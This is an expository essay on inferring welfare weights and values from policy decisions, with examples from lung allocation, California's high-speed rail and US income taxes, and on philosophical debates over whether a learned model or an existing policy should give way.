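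Lung transplants also increased by about 22 per cent, from 2,743 in 2022 (*Identical versus compatible blood typing*) to 3,340 in 2024 (*A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies*). This is poor evidence for the policy, because the number had been rising since the pandemic and a new ranking doesn't create donors. The number of patients joining the list grew too, from 3,161 to 3,710. More transplants could by themselves have reduced deaths, so simply comparing the years before and after the change can't show whether the new weights achieved the 40 per cent reduction seen in the simulation.

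The OPTN chose lungs as the first organ to convert because the LAS already measured both urgency and survival. By 2020 the OPTN had started work on kidneys and pancreases, with livers and intestines to follow and hearts near the end. Alcorn expected the other committees to reuse the methods but choose their own weights. Two of the MIT researchers had originally proposed the approach of starting from outcomes for kidney allocation in 2013.

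## Why a learned model and a policy can disagree

The weights that Stewart and colleagues inferred from the old lung rules put distance far above medical need, which almost nobody in the later survey wanted. The people who wrote the rules may not have wanted it either. Inferred weights can differ from the priorities of the people behind a policy for several reasons, some of which come from the analysis.

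An official who values everyone equally might expect a programme to bring each member of group A 10 units of welfare and each member of group B 8, and so serve A first. If A actually gains only 5 while B gains 8, an analyst who has measured the true gains sees her choose 5 units over 8. If he assumes that she knew the true gains, he infers that 5w_A is greater than 8w_B, where w_A and w_B are the welfare weights she gives the two groups. He then wrongly concludes that she gives A more than 1.6 times B's weight. If he had used the gains she expected, he would have found only that 10w_A is greater than 8w_B, so A's weight is more than 0.8 times B's, which is consistent with equal weights.

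Causes other than a mistaken belief can produce the same result. In each row below, the analyst again estimates that A gains 5 and B gains 8, and an official who weights both groups equally serves A.

| Explanation | Why she might serve A | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Badly measured benefits | A really gains 10, and the analyst's survey missed half | A second way of measuring the gains |
| Mistaken beliefs | She expected A to gain 10 | Her forecasts, or her choice after she learns the true gains |
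| Omitted outcomes | A also gains 4 units of something the analyst left out | Weights that change when he adds the outcome |
| Legal or budget limits | Helping B costs twice as much | Cost records, or a change in the law or the budget |
| Political aims | A's votes are easier to win | Different treatment of areas with equal gains but different voters |
| Several decision-makers | Serving A was part of a bargain | Minutes and individual votes |

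### Wrong estimates and wrong beliefs

The first two rows lead to the same false inference but call for different remedies. If the analyst mismeasured the gains, he should correct his estimate and leave the policy alone. If the official misjudged them, she may want to change the policy.

Random errors in the analyst's estimates of how much people gain tend to make favouritism look stronger. They weaken the apparent link between people's gains and their ranking, so a model may attribute to welfare weights some of the priority that officials gave because of the gains. Björkegren and colleagues checked for this in their study of PROGRESA using simulation extrapolation, in which an analyst adds more noise to the predicted gains, records how the estimated weights change, and extends the trend backwards to estimate the weights without noise. The PROGRESA weights hardly changed. But the technique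 can't detect a consistent error, such as a survey that misses the same kind of benefit in every household of one group.

To find out whether the official was mistaken, the analyst can look for forecasts she wrote before the decision, or tell her the true gains and see whether she changes her mind. If she switches to B, then 5w_A is less than 8w_B, so her weight on A is less than 1.6 times her weight on B, but the two weights need not be equal. He can narrow the range by asking what she would do if A's gain were different and B's stayed at 8. If she would serve A when its members gain 9 but not when they gain 7, her weight on A is between 0.89 and 1.14 times her weight on B. This assumes that she believes the figures he gives her.

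### Outcomes that the analyst left out

An analyst can look for omitted outcomes by adding candidates to the model one at a time. If A's apparent advantage disappears when he includes, for example, time saved on childcare, he has probably found what the official was considering.

Leaving out a personal characteristic can be just as misleading. Björkegren and colleagues give the example of a racially biased policy. An analyst who doesn't allow race to affect the welfare weights may conclude that the policy favours whichever income level is most common in the favoured race. They therefore recommend including characteristics that people suspect of causing bias as well as those that ought to count.

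An omitted outcome and a prediction error are hard to tell apart when both could explain the same decision. Suppose a judge decides which defendants to release before trial, and an analyst estimates each defendant's risk of missing the hearing. The judge releases a man with a 30 per cent risk and jails one with a 10 per cent risk. She may have misjudged the risks, or she may have feared that the second man would threaten a witness, a risk the analyst didn't measure.

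The analyst could measure threats to witnesses and see whether the judge's decisions then make sense. He could also compare defendants who face the same charge and have similar records but differ in something that predicts attendance and gives her no other reason to treat them differently. If she regularly jails the lower-risk defendants in these comparisons, prediction error becomes the more likely explanation. The assumption that she has no other reason is the exclusion restriction again, and it can fail in the same way. The analyst's own predictions are also uncertain, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come to court. He bases his estimates for jailed defendants on released ones who look similar on paper but may have seemed quite different to the judge.

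### Choices that were never available

In the table, an official with a fixed budget serves A because helping B costs twice as much. A pound spent on A does 5 units of good, while two pounds spent on B do 8, or 4 per pound. An analyst who knows the costs can divide each gain by its cost and will find no favouritism.

A legal limit is harder to recognise from the decisions. If a statute reserves the programme for A, the official will serve A even if B's gain rises from 8 to 80, but so would an official with an overwhelming preference for A. A change in the law would distinguish the two cases, because an official who was only obeying it would start to serve B. Until then, the analyst should leave out comparisons with options that the official had no power to choose.

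That can be hard, because the people who make a decision sometimes help write the limits on it. The high-speed rail proposal that Californians voted on in November 2008 required the line to connect San Francisco to Los Angeles and Anaheim, stop in the Central Valley and several other regions, and have no more than 24 stations. A station in the Central Valley could therefore result from the law. But the text of the law came out of years of planning by authorities who expected to need the public's votes.

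### Votes and California's high-speed railway

A proposal to raise nearly $10 billion in bonds passed with 52.6 per cent of the vote. Fajgelbaum, Gaubert and colleagues (2023) used this vote in *Political Preferences and Transport Infrastructure* to infer how much the planners cared about political support.

The researchers first built a model of how Californians travel for work, business and leisure, and used it to predict how much the railway would raise real incomes in each of 7,866 census tracts. They then estimated how strongly the vote in each tract responded to the predicted gain. Simply comparing gains with votes could mislead, because planners might have put stations where people already liked the idea or needed persuading. So the researchers also used random placements of stations along routes that engineers had identified years earlier. This raised the estimated response from about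 18 to 22, which suggests that the real plan favoured places otherwise less inclined to vote yes.

The response enters the formula

change in the yes vote = 22 × v × (1 − v) × change in income

where v is the share already voting yes. In an evenly divided tract, v × (1 − v) is 0.25, so an extra income gain of 1 per cent would raise the yes vote by 5.5 percentage points. Winning one more point takes a gain of about 0.2 per cent. In a tract where 80 per cent already vote yes, it takes almost 0.3 per cent. A planner who wants votes should therefore avoid giving extra benefits to places that already support the railway, and in California those were mainly the big city centres.

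To infer the planners' priorities, Fajgelbaum and colleagues assumed that the planners chose the stations to maximise

total value = weighted income gains + λ × yes votes

where λ is the weight on votes. They compared the real plan with hundreds of alternatives that each moved one station. Suppose one move would have raised the income gains by 3 units and lost 1 unit of votes. The planners didn't make it, so λ is at least 3. If they also passed up a move that would have won 1 unit of votes and lost 10 units of income, such as shifting the station in downtown Los Angeles towards Anaheim, λ is at most 10. The researchers averaged over groups of moves because the planners could not have predicted the effects of each one exactly.

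The estimated weight on votes was above zero in every version. In the simplest version, the 95 per cent range ran from 1.9 to 11.1, on a scale where the average weight on residents' income is 1. The planners also seemed to give more weight to areas with many college graduates.

Fajgelbaum and colleagues then set λ to zero, kept the planners' other weights, and searched for the best places for the 24 stations. Several stations moved from suburbs and outlying towns, such as Palmdale, Burbank and Escondido, towards the centres of the big metropolitan areas. At the costs the authorities projected in 2008, this alternative raised average income by 0.32 per cent, compared with 0.16 per cent for the real plan. At the higher costs projected in 2022, the alternative lowered average income by 0.13 per cent and the real plan lowered it by 0.21 per cent.

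The alternative's share of the vote would have been only 0.15 percentage points lower. On these figures, the planners gave up half of the railway's expected benefit for a very small gain in support, and the proposal would have passed without that gain. They could not have known the result in advance, but they gave up enough that other explanations are worth considering.

One such explanation is cost. Fajgelbaum and colleagues say that the main shortcoming of their method is that it can't allow for unobserved factors, such as local costs, that affect where planners want stations. If stations in city centres were more expensive to build, planners would have avoided them even if they didn't care about votes. The method would attribute at least some of this to politics, because votes were also hardest to win there. The same would happen if planners had consistently underestimated the benefits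 of city-centre stations, since the method treats their errors as random. The model implies that they did make errors, because some of the moves they passed up would have increased both income and votes. Detailed data on construction costs at each possible site would help to separate the effects of politics and cost.

Votes don't explain every choice the planners made, such as their rejection of a shorter, cheaper route along the I-5 highway. When Fajgelbaum and colleagues placed stations along that route for a planner with no interest in votes, the result was slightly worse than the chosen route because it served fewer places.

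Estimates of planners' values also depend on the model of benefits. An earlier version of the study, *Political Preferences and the Spatial Distribution of Infrastructure* (2023), found that planners favoured densely populated areas as well as votes and college graduates. The revised version could no longer rule out that density made no difference. The weight on votes is more convincing because it was positive in both versions.

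### When nobody's values fit

The "planner" in this study stands for a long process that involved politicians and engineers. Treating a group as one person with one set of values is convenient, but the group's decisions may not fit any single set of values, even if each member's own values are consistent.

Suppose three officials choose between sites X, Y and Z by majority vote. The first ranks them X, Y, Z, the second Y, Z, X, and the third Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. No scores can reproduce these results, because X would have to score higher than Y, Y higher than Z, and Z higher than X. An analyst who saw only the group's decisions might conclude that one careless official had made them.

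The group chooses Z if it votes on X and Y first and then puts the winner against Z, but it chooses X if it starts with Y and Z. An outcome that depends on the order of the votes is some evidence of a divided group, although a single indecisive person may also respond to the order of the options. Records of individual votes are better evidence because the analyst can fit a separate model to each member.

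When officials bargain, so that one gets her road and another gets his clinic, an analyst may be able to find weights that fit both decisions, but those weights may not match any official's own. They describe the terms of the bargain, and may stop fitting as soon as one of the officials leaves.

### Three assumptions about American taxes

Beliefs, politics and values can all affect the same policy, and a single number estimated from that policy may reflect all three. Lockwood and Weinzierl (2016), in *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy*, found this when they applied the inverse-optimum method to American income taxes from 1979 to 2010.

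At an assumed elasticity of taxable income of 0.3, which is in line with most research, the implied weight on the highest-earning 1 per cent was above 0.6 in 1990, 2000 and 2010, compared with an average of 1 for the whole population. Economists who design taxes usually assume that this weight is close to zero. If the value of income is logarithmic, for instance, another dollar for an average member of the top 1 per cent in 2007 was worth only 3.9 per cent as much as one for the median family. The weights were also nearly equal across the bottom 80 per cent, whereas on the usual assumptions a dollar for someone with $60,000 should count only a third as much as a dollar for someone with $20,000.

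This leads to what Lockwood and Weinzierl call a trilemma. At most two of these statements can be true:

- The inferred weights reflect society's values, despite the flaws of the political system.
- People believe that the elasticity is within the range that economists usually find.
- Society gives the highest earners very little weight.

The first two claims together imply a weight on the top 1 per cent well above zero, which contradicts the third. Keeping the first and third means supposing that people believe the elasticity is from about 1.0 to more than 1.4, when most estimates are between 0.1 and 0.4. Keeping the last two means accepting that taxes don't express what society wants.

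A single tax rate can't determine both the elasticity and the weight on top earners. Lockwood and Weinzierl quote a calculation by the economists Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez in which a top rate of 42.5 per cent is optimal if the elasticity is 0.25 and the weight is 0.72, but also if the elasticity is 0.9 and the weight is zero. A government that cares about the rich would therefore choose the same rate as one that doesn't but expects them to respond more strongly to taxes.

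The years before 1987 make the puzzle worse. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 cut the top rate on earnings from 50 to 28 per cent. In the formula for top incomes, with an elasticity of 0.3 and a Pareto parameter of 1.5, this cut alone raises the weight on top earners from 0.55 to about 0.8. Perhaps the country's values or beliefs changed sharply within a few years. Lockwood and Weinzierl suggest that values may instead have stayed the same, and that the reform fixed a tax system that had reflected them poorly.

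The choice of weights affects how we evaluate the economy. With the weights implied by the 2010 tax system, Americans should have been willing to give up 4.3 per cent of their economic growth since 1979 to have all incomes grow at the same rate. With the 1980 weights, the figure is 12.5 per cent.

Lockwood and Weinzierl looked for evidence on each possible explanation. They found little evidence that policymakers believed the elasticity was very large. The Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress, had used figures between 0.1 and 0.4 since 1978. Some economists did estimate elasticities above 1 for high earners after the tax cuts of the 1980s, but later research attributed much of this to people changing when they received income. Nobody seems to have asked the public directly how large it believed the elasticity was.

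Survey results at first seemed to support the explanation that politics distorts taxes. Only about 35 per cent of Americans thought that the political system served the average citizen. In Gallup polls between 1992 and 2014, a clear majority consistently said that people with high incomes paid too little tax.

Lockwood and Weinzierl then put the Gallup question to about 200 online workers, after showing some of them facts about income and taxes. They reweighted the answers to match the political views of Gallup's respondents.

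| What respondents saw first | Share who said the rich pay too little |
|---|---|
| No information | 71% |
| Each group's share of national income | 59% |
| Each group's share of federal income tax | 34% |
| Both | 48% |

Each figure comes from only about 40 to 55 people, so the percentages are uncertain, but the drop from 71 to 34 percent is large. The public may object less to the existing taxes once it knows who pays them. Seeing only the tax shares may also have misled respondents, since the rich pay a large share of taxes partly because they earn a large share of income. Lockwood and Weinzierl describe the evidence as inconclusive and leave open the third explanation, that Americans give high earners more weight than economists assume.

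### Opposite values and opposite reasoning

Collecting more tax records won't resolve the trilemma, because each new record can also fit several combinations of values and beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a much more general version of this point in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Their argument is about machines that try to learn what people want by watching them, but it applies equally to an economist who watches a government.

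They divide a person into two parts. One is a reward function, R, which states how much she values each action in each situation. The other is a planner, p, which turns those values into actions and contains all of her reasoning, good or bad. Together they produce her policy, π, meaning what she would do in every possible situation:

p(R) = π

An observer who knows π completely still can't work out R, because every R fits π with some planner p. For example, a planner that ignores R and always produces π fits any R. So the official who serves A could have any of the following combinations of values and reasoning.

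| Her values | Her reasoning |
|---|---|
| She wants to do as much good as possible | She picks what she thinks will best serve her values |
| She wants to do as little good as possible | She picks what she thinks will worst serve her values |
| She values only doing exactly what she does | She picks the action she values most |
| She has no values | She follows a routine |

The second row reverses both parts of the first. Armstrong and Mindermann define the reverse of a planner, −p, as one that does with any values what p would do with the opposite values. So −p applied to −R gives the same result as p applied to R, because the two reversals cancel. Someone with opposite values and opposite reasoning would behave identically in every case, so observing more of her behaviour could not show which row describes her.

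Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest of the theories that fit equally well, doesn't help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its values. The second row's program is hardly longer than the first row's, since it only adds two minus signs.

The last two rows may even be simpler than the truth. Any combination that fits her behaviour also provides a way to compute it, so no combination can be much simpler than a description of the behaviour, and the last two rows consist of little more than that description. A realistic account of her reasoning would have to specify many biases in detail. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and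 Mindermann conjecture that this detail would make a realistic account more complex than the absurd alternatives. Their argument about the reversed planner doesn't depend on this conjecture.

Even to reject the idea that an official wants to do harm and keeps failing, which no economist would seriously propose, we need an assumption about how people think. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. The basic choice model makes one by assuming that people usually pick the option they value more and that their mistakes are random. This rules out the official with reversed reasoning and the one who follows a routine. The model also assumes that an option's value depends on how much people gain, which rules out the official who values only doing exactly what she does. These exclusions seem reasonable, but treating mistakes as random also rules out a much more realistic case, the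 official who consistently overestimates A's gains. If she makes the same mistake a thousand times, it will be estimated as a preference for A, and the additional cases will only make the wrong estimate look more precise.

### Evidence from outside the decisions

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of learning what people value. People constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and these judgements often agree. The theorem implies that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from behaviour alone. Stating a few such assumptions and learning the rest from data might be enough to work out what people value.

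One approach is to look at how someone reached a decision. In an example by Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand, three kings and two tens. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls his bet, so the player with the better cards will win the money. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and think he will because he seems confident. She would call his bet in both cases, even though the values behind it are opposite. But an observer who could see that she calculated the odds from the cards and ignored Bob's manner would conclude that she wanted the money.

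For a government, the closest equivalents are forecasts, minutes and impact assessments. Bastani and Lundberg used Swedish government reports in this way. These documents help only if they were part of the decision, because an official who has already decided to serve A can write a forecast to justify it. An observer of Alice likewise has to be sure that what looks like a calculation about cards really is one.

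Analysts can also get evidence from experiments that change what people believe and leave everything else the same. If randomly chosen officials see accurate figures for A's gains and rank A lower than colleagues who didn't see them, beliefs explain at least part of A's position. Lockwood and Weinzierl's survey used the same design with members of the public. They think better data on what people believe about the costs and benefits of redistribution is feasible to collect and necessary for progress.

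Answers to such questions are also behaviour, so interpreting them requires assumptions, for example that people understand the question and answer honestly. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people described their values differently when the order of the questions changed. Other participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one side.

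When outside evidence is missing, an analyst can still report how the result depends on his assumptions. He could publish three estimates for the official who served A: her weight on A is more than 1.6 times her weight on B if she expected A to gain 5, more than 1.0 times if she expected 8, and more than 0.8 times if she expected 10. Lockwood and Weinzierl similarly plot the implied weight on the top 1 per cent for a range of elasticities. A critic accusing the official of favouritism then has to argue that she knew how little A would gain.

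## Whether the model or the policy should give way

An analyst who knows why a learned model and a policy disagree can often tell what should change. The model should change if its estimates were wrong, the policy if officials misjudged its effects, and the law if a statute left officials no choice. Some disagreements remain after these corrections. Suppose a city's housing office gives families with children twice the welfare weight of single adults, while a model fitted to residents' choices gives both groups equal weight. If both estimates are accurate, the office knows how much each household gains, and no law or bargain explains the difference, then the office and the residents value different things. More data of the same kind won't show who is right.

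### Three positions

Someone who treats the policy as the standard will refit the model to match it. The main argument for this is that officials answer to voters and courts, whereas analysts are unelected. In 1968, the economist Burton Weisbrod similarly proposed that cost–benefit analysts infer the weights they give different groups from projects the government had already chosen. Saez and Stantcheva (2016), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*, also adjust theory towards practice. One advantage they claim for their method is that suitable weights can help reconcile standard tax theory with the taxes governments actually levy.

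Others think that a model can reflect better values than a policy does, and that the policy should then change. They have a strong argument from history. In a philosophy dissertation on the importance of the far future, Beckstead (2013) points out that people were once confident in moral views about slaves, women and ethnic minorities that now seem absurd. He infers that we probably make similar mistakes. An analyst who fitted a model to the laws of a slave-owning state could have predicted its decisions very well, and she would have been right to reject that model in favour of one that weighted everyone equally. But this argument supports a model over a policy only if the model's values come from a better source. If the residents share the officials' prejudices, a model learned from the residents will reproduce them.

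On a third view, neither the model nor the policy has final authority. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls described a method he called reflective equilibrium. A person starts with the moral judgements she is most confident about and looks for principles that account for them. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, she revises whichever she finds less credible and continues until they fit together. A new case can start the process again.

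In the housing dispute, the office might explain that children aren't responsible for their situation. Residents could then reconsider their answers. The office would also have to consider whether it would give the same priority to a single adult whose home burned down. If not, its reason doesn't fully explain its policy. The committee that replaced the old rules for donor lungs did something similar when it revised its own weights after seeing the results they would produce.

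Rawls's method is the most defensible of these positions, because officials, survey respondents and analysts can all be wrong. But it leaves open how much confidence each judgement deserves, and people who start from different judgements may end up with different principles.

### The premise that each method needs

Even an accurate model of what residents value doesn't show that the office should share those values. David Hume complained in the eighteenth century that writers on morality move from "is" to "ought" without explanation. To avoid this, an analyst needs to explain why the residents' values should guide the office, and that explanation depends on where the values came from.

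| Source of the values | Added premise | How the premise can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Ethicists' verdicts | Ethicists judge these cases better than other people do | Ethicists with the same training may share its mistakes |
| The public's choices | The public has the authority to decide, or its intuitions are reliable | Respondents may be unrepresentative, or may have answered in seconds |
| Health and life-satisfaction data | Policy should aim at welfare, measured and weighted in this way | Rights or desert may also matter |
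| Past allocations | The officials had the authority to decide and used it well | Lobbying or prejudice may have shaped the decisions |

Democratic authority and reliable intuition are different possible reasons for following the public. If the public has authority, the office should follow its decision even when the decision is mistaken, just as a losing candidate accepts an election result. But a survey isn't an election, and the public's authority may have limits. Someone who thinks no majority may decide whose life counts for less can accept every figure from the Moral Machine and still support the German ban on choosing victims by age.

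An argument that relies on people's intuitions being reliable doesn't require anyone to have a mandate, but it does make evidence of error relevant. An analyst should give less weight to answers that change with the order of the questions. An appeal to expertise also depends on reliability, which is hard to check in ethics because ethicists can mostly compare their verdicts only with other verdicts, whereas doctors who predict survival can compare their predictions with what happens to their patients.

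### Weights from past decisions

Weisbrod's proposal led to the objection that any method that infers values from a government's past decisions will tend to recommend what the government would have chosen anyway. Suppose a government once built a canal worth $6 million to poor farmers instead of a dam worth $9 million to rich ones, at the same cost. If only these benefits mattered, a dollar to the poor must have counted for at least 1.5 times as much as a dollar to the rich. The government must now choose between a project worth $7 million to the poor and one worth $10 million to the rich. An analyst who applies the weight of 1.5 will recommend the project for the poor, which the government would probably have chosen without her.

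Critics objected that this is circular. If the past decisions were right, officials could continue as before and save the cost of the analysis. If they were wrong, the analyst repeats the mistake and makes it look like a technical result.

However, such weights can still show that a government's decisions conflict. Suppose another department chose a road worth $9 million to the rich over one worth $7 million to the poor. This choice implies that a dollar to the poor counts for at most about 1.3 times as much as a dollar to the rich, so no single weight fits both decisions. An auditor can object without knowing the right weight, because if both departments had made the opposite choice, the rich would still have gained $9 million and the poor would have gained $7 million instead of $6 million.

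This reply defends the method as an audit but not as a guide to what is right, because a government that undervalued the poor in every decision would pass the audit. An apparent conflict may also have an innocent explanation, for example that the road for the rich would prevent more accidents.

The objection is weaker when the weights come from a different area of policy. Hendren's come from the income tax, so recommendations based on them needn't resemble past decisions about other programmes.

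### Moral theories as curves

To explain how much confidence a moral judgement deserves, Beckstead treats intuitions as data points that contain errors, and moral theories as curves drawn through them. A scientist can always find a complicated curve that passes through every point. It will usually predict new points less well than a simpler curve that misses a few, because it fits both the pattern and the errors. Beckstead thinks the same rules of evidence apply to science and ethics, and doesn't offer the comparison as an analogy.

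By Bayes's rule, the probability of a theory after seeing the evidence is proportional to

prior probability × probability of these intuitions if the theory is true.

The prior probability covers everything the person believed beforehand, including background knowledge, hunches, and general standards such as a preference for simple theories.

Suppose that intuitions about cases are right 80 per cent of the time and that their errors are independent. A simple theory agrees with nine intuitions out of ten, and a more complicated rival agrees with all ten by making an exception for the tenth case. The tenth intuition is four times as likely if the rival is true (80 per cent against 20), so the rival gains on the simple theory by a factor of four. If the simple theory was ten times as plausible to begin with, it is still ahead, and the tenth intuition is probably a mistake. If intuitions are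 right only 60 per cent of the time, the rival gains by a factor of 1.5. The less reliable intuitions are, the more the conclusion depends on how plausible each theory was to begin with. An intuition is no evidence for either theory if people would have it whichever one was true.

A common objection is that a theory can't be more plausible than its least plausible implication. Beckstead accepts this as a rule of probability but denies that it makes one counterexample decisive. If a theory accounts well for many other intuitions and has no equally good rival, that success also makes its strange implication more plausible.

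The calculation changes if the errors have a common cause. If each intuition is 80 per cent reliable, ten independent ones that all favour the rival would multiply its odds by about a million. But if the ten are variations on one case, and a single bias could have produced them all, they count for little more than one. Beckstead compares this to a compass that someone has set to point the wrong way. Reading it more often doesn't help you find north. The Moral Machine's millions of answers have the same limitation if most respondents share a bias.

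Beckstead recommends being especially suspicious of intuitions that fit a known pattern of bias, even if we feel sure that the bias didn't cause them, and of intuitions that belong to a set of deeply held convictions that can't all be true. He gives such intuitions less weight, and they should give way when the remaining evidence favours a theory that conflicts with them.

Some counterexamples should still lead us to reject a theory. They are strongest when the theory's supporters didn't foresee the implication, when the case is unlike those they had in mind, and when it depends on an ordinary judgement that people hold firmly. Beckstead's example is average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average welfare. If many people who suffer slightly less are added to a world in which everybody suffers terribly, the average rises, so the theory implies that the world has improved. Its supporters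 were probably thinking of trade-offs between the number of happy people and how happy they are.

In the housing dispute, this approach requires looking for errors on both sides. If officials tend to favour applicants from their own part of the city, their judgements should count for less. The residents' judgements should also count for less if the residents pictured single adults as students rather than as people leaving hospital.

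Nobody can yet do this calculation for a real moral disagreement, and Beckstead recommends his approach as a guide to informal judgement. The approach also rests on contested assumptions. The philosophers Thomas Nagel and Larry Temkin doubt that simplicity is a mark of truth in ethics, and people who think there are no moral truths will reject the idea that intuitions can be wrong about them. Beckstead also cites the unreliability of intuition to explain why few people accept his own conclusion, that shaping the far future matters more than almost anything else. A reader who finds that conclusion implausible may ask why Beckstead's arguments are less prone to error than the intuition against it.

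### When fairness becomes a weight

An analyst may decide that a policy reflects a real value that her model leaves out. She then has to add it, and changing the welfare weights looks like the easiest way. In standard utilitarian tax theory, the weight on another euro for somebody depends on how much it would add to her welfare. Saez and Stantcheva let the weight depend on other things that matter to fairness. Their examples include:

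- Libertarian weights, which are larger for people who already pay more tax.
- Poverty weights, which are 1 for people below the poverty line and 0 for everyone else.
- Equality-of-opportunity weights, which depend on how a person's income ranks among people from a similar background.

A small tax reform that leaves total revenue unchanged is an improvement if

g₁Δ₁ + g₂Δ₂ + g₃Δ₃ + … < 0

where Δ₁ is the change in the first person's tax and g₁ is her weight. Saez and Stantcheva don't need a formula that ranks whole tax systems. They need only the weights at the current one, and the usual formulas for the best tax keep their form.

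In *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies* (2021; final version in the *American Economic Review*, 2024), Sher proved that these weights can produce contradictory rankings. A small case adapted from his examples shows how the contradiction arises.

Groups A and B are the same size, and their members are alike in every way that matters. For someone who earns z thousand euros, the effort and lost leisure of working are equivalent to losing z²/80 thousand euros. One tax is a fixed fee of €15,000, and the other takes 50 per cent of earnings. People choose to earn less under the percentage tax because it discourages work.

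| Thousands of euros per person | Fixed fee | 50 per cent tax |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | 40 | 20 |
| Tax paid | 15 | 10 |
| Cost of work | 20 | 5 |
| Left after tax and the cost of work | 5 | 5 |

Everybody is equally well off under either tax. Under plan X, group A pays the fee and group B pays the percentage tax. Plan Y swaps them. Now apply libertarian weights:

1. Each person is as well off under X as under Y, and the two plans raise the same revenue. With no gains or losses to weigh, X and Y are equally good.
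2. Under X, members of A pay more tax and so have larger weights. Taking one euro from each of them and giving it to a member of B makes X worse.
3. Under Y, members of B pay more tax, so the same transfer makes Y better.
4. The transfer doesn't change how much anyone works. Each person is therefore as well off under X with the transfer as under Y with the transfer, so these two are equally good.

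X is better than X with the transfer, and X with the transfer is as good as Y with the transfer. Y with the transfer is better than Y, and Y is as good as X. So X is better than itself.

A utilitarian avoids the contradiction because each person is equally well off under X and Y. Nobody's weight changes between the plans, so the transfer is equally good or bad under both. Sher proves that, in general, the weights are consistent only if each person's weight stays the same whenever her welfare does. He calls such weights "structurally utilitarian", though they can still differ between people according to fixed characteristics, such as ethnicity. The proof assumes that giving people a fixed sum doesn't change how much they work, and the exact condition would be different without that assumption.

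Sher's result doesn't apply to weights that an economist estimates for one tax system and then holds constant, because constant weights can't lead to contradictory judgments. Contradictions can arise when the weights change with something that people can alter in response to a policy, such as earnings or tax paid. Poverty weights have this problem because they depend on consumption.

A defender could answer that tax theorists want to find the best tax, not rank all of them. Sher replies that calling a tax the best means comparing it with the alternatives, so there is no reason to trust the answer if the comparisons are incoherent.

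His own diagnosis is that a weight misrepresents the libertarian's objection. A libertarian who believes that people are entitled to their earnings thinks that taxing them is wrong, or at least bad in itself. She doesn't think that money is worth more in the hands of heavily taxed people. Sher suggests giving this concern its own term:

total value = α × total welfare − (1 − α) × badness of the taxes people pay

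where α is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose each further euro of tax is a worse violation than the one before. Y with the transfer is then better than X with the transfer, because it spreads taxes more evenly, although nobody is better or worse off. Step 4 fails and the contradiction disappears.

However, this formula can favour a policy that leaves everyone worse off but violates their entitlements less. Sher thinks that taking rights seriously involves accepting such results. He contrasts this with the view of Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, who treat the same conflict as a reason to assess policies by welfare alone. If a policy sacrifices some welfare for fairness, their reasoning implies that the policy should change, while Sher's implies that a model based only on welfare may be at fault.

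The same problem can affect a model learned from decisions. Suppose a hospital never treats competent patients against their will. An analyst who fits a weighted sum to its records will estimate a large but finite weight on refusal, so her model will predict that the hospital would force treatment on a patient if the health benefit were big enough. What people deserve can be just as hard to express as a weight. Someone may think that a wrongly imprisoned man deserves a public apology even if it wouldn't make him any better off, and a weight on his gains would then give the apology no value.

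Sher's argument is compatible with obligations that don't come from ranking outcomes. The analyst could therefore treat a patient's refusal as a constraint, by removing every option that involves forced treatment and then ranking the rest by their benefits. If she kept the weighted sum instead, a large enough benefit would still outweigh the refusal, even if she raised its weight after every disagreement with the hospital.
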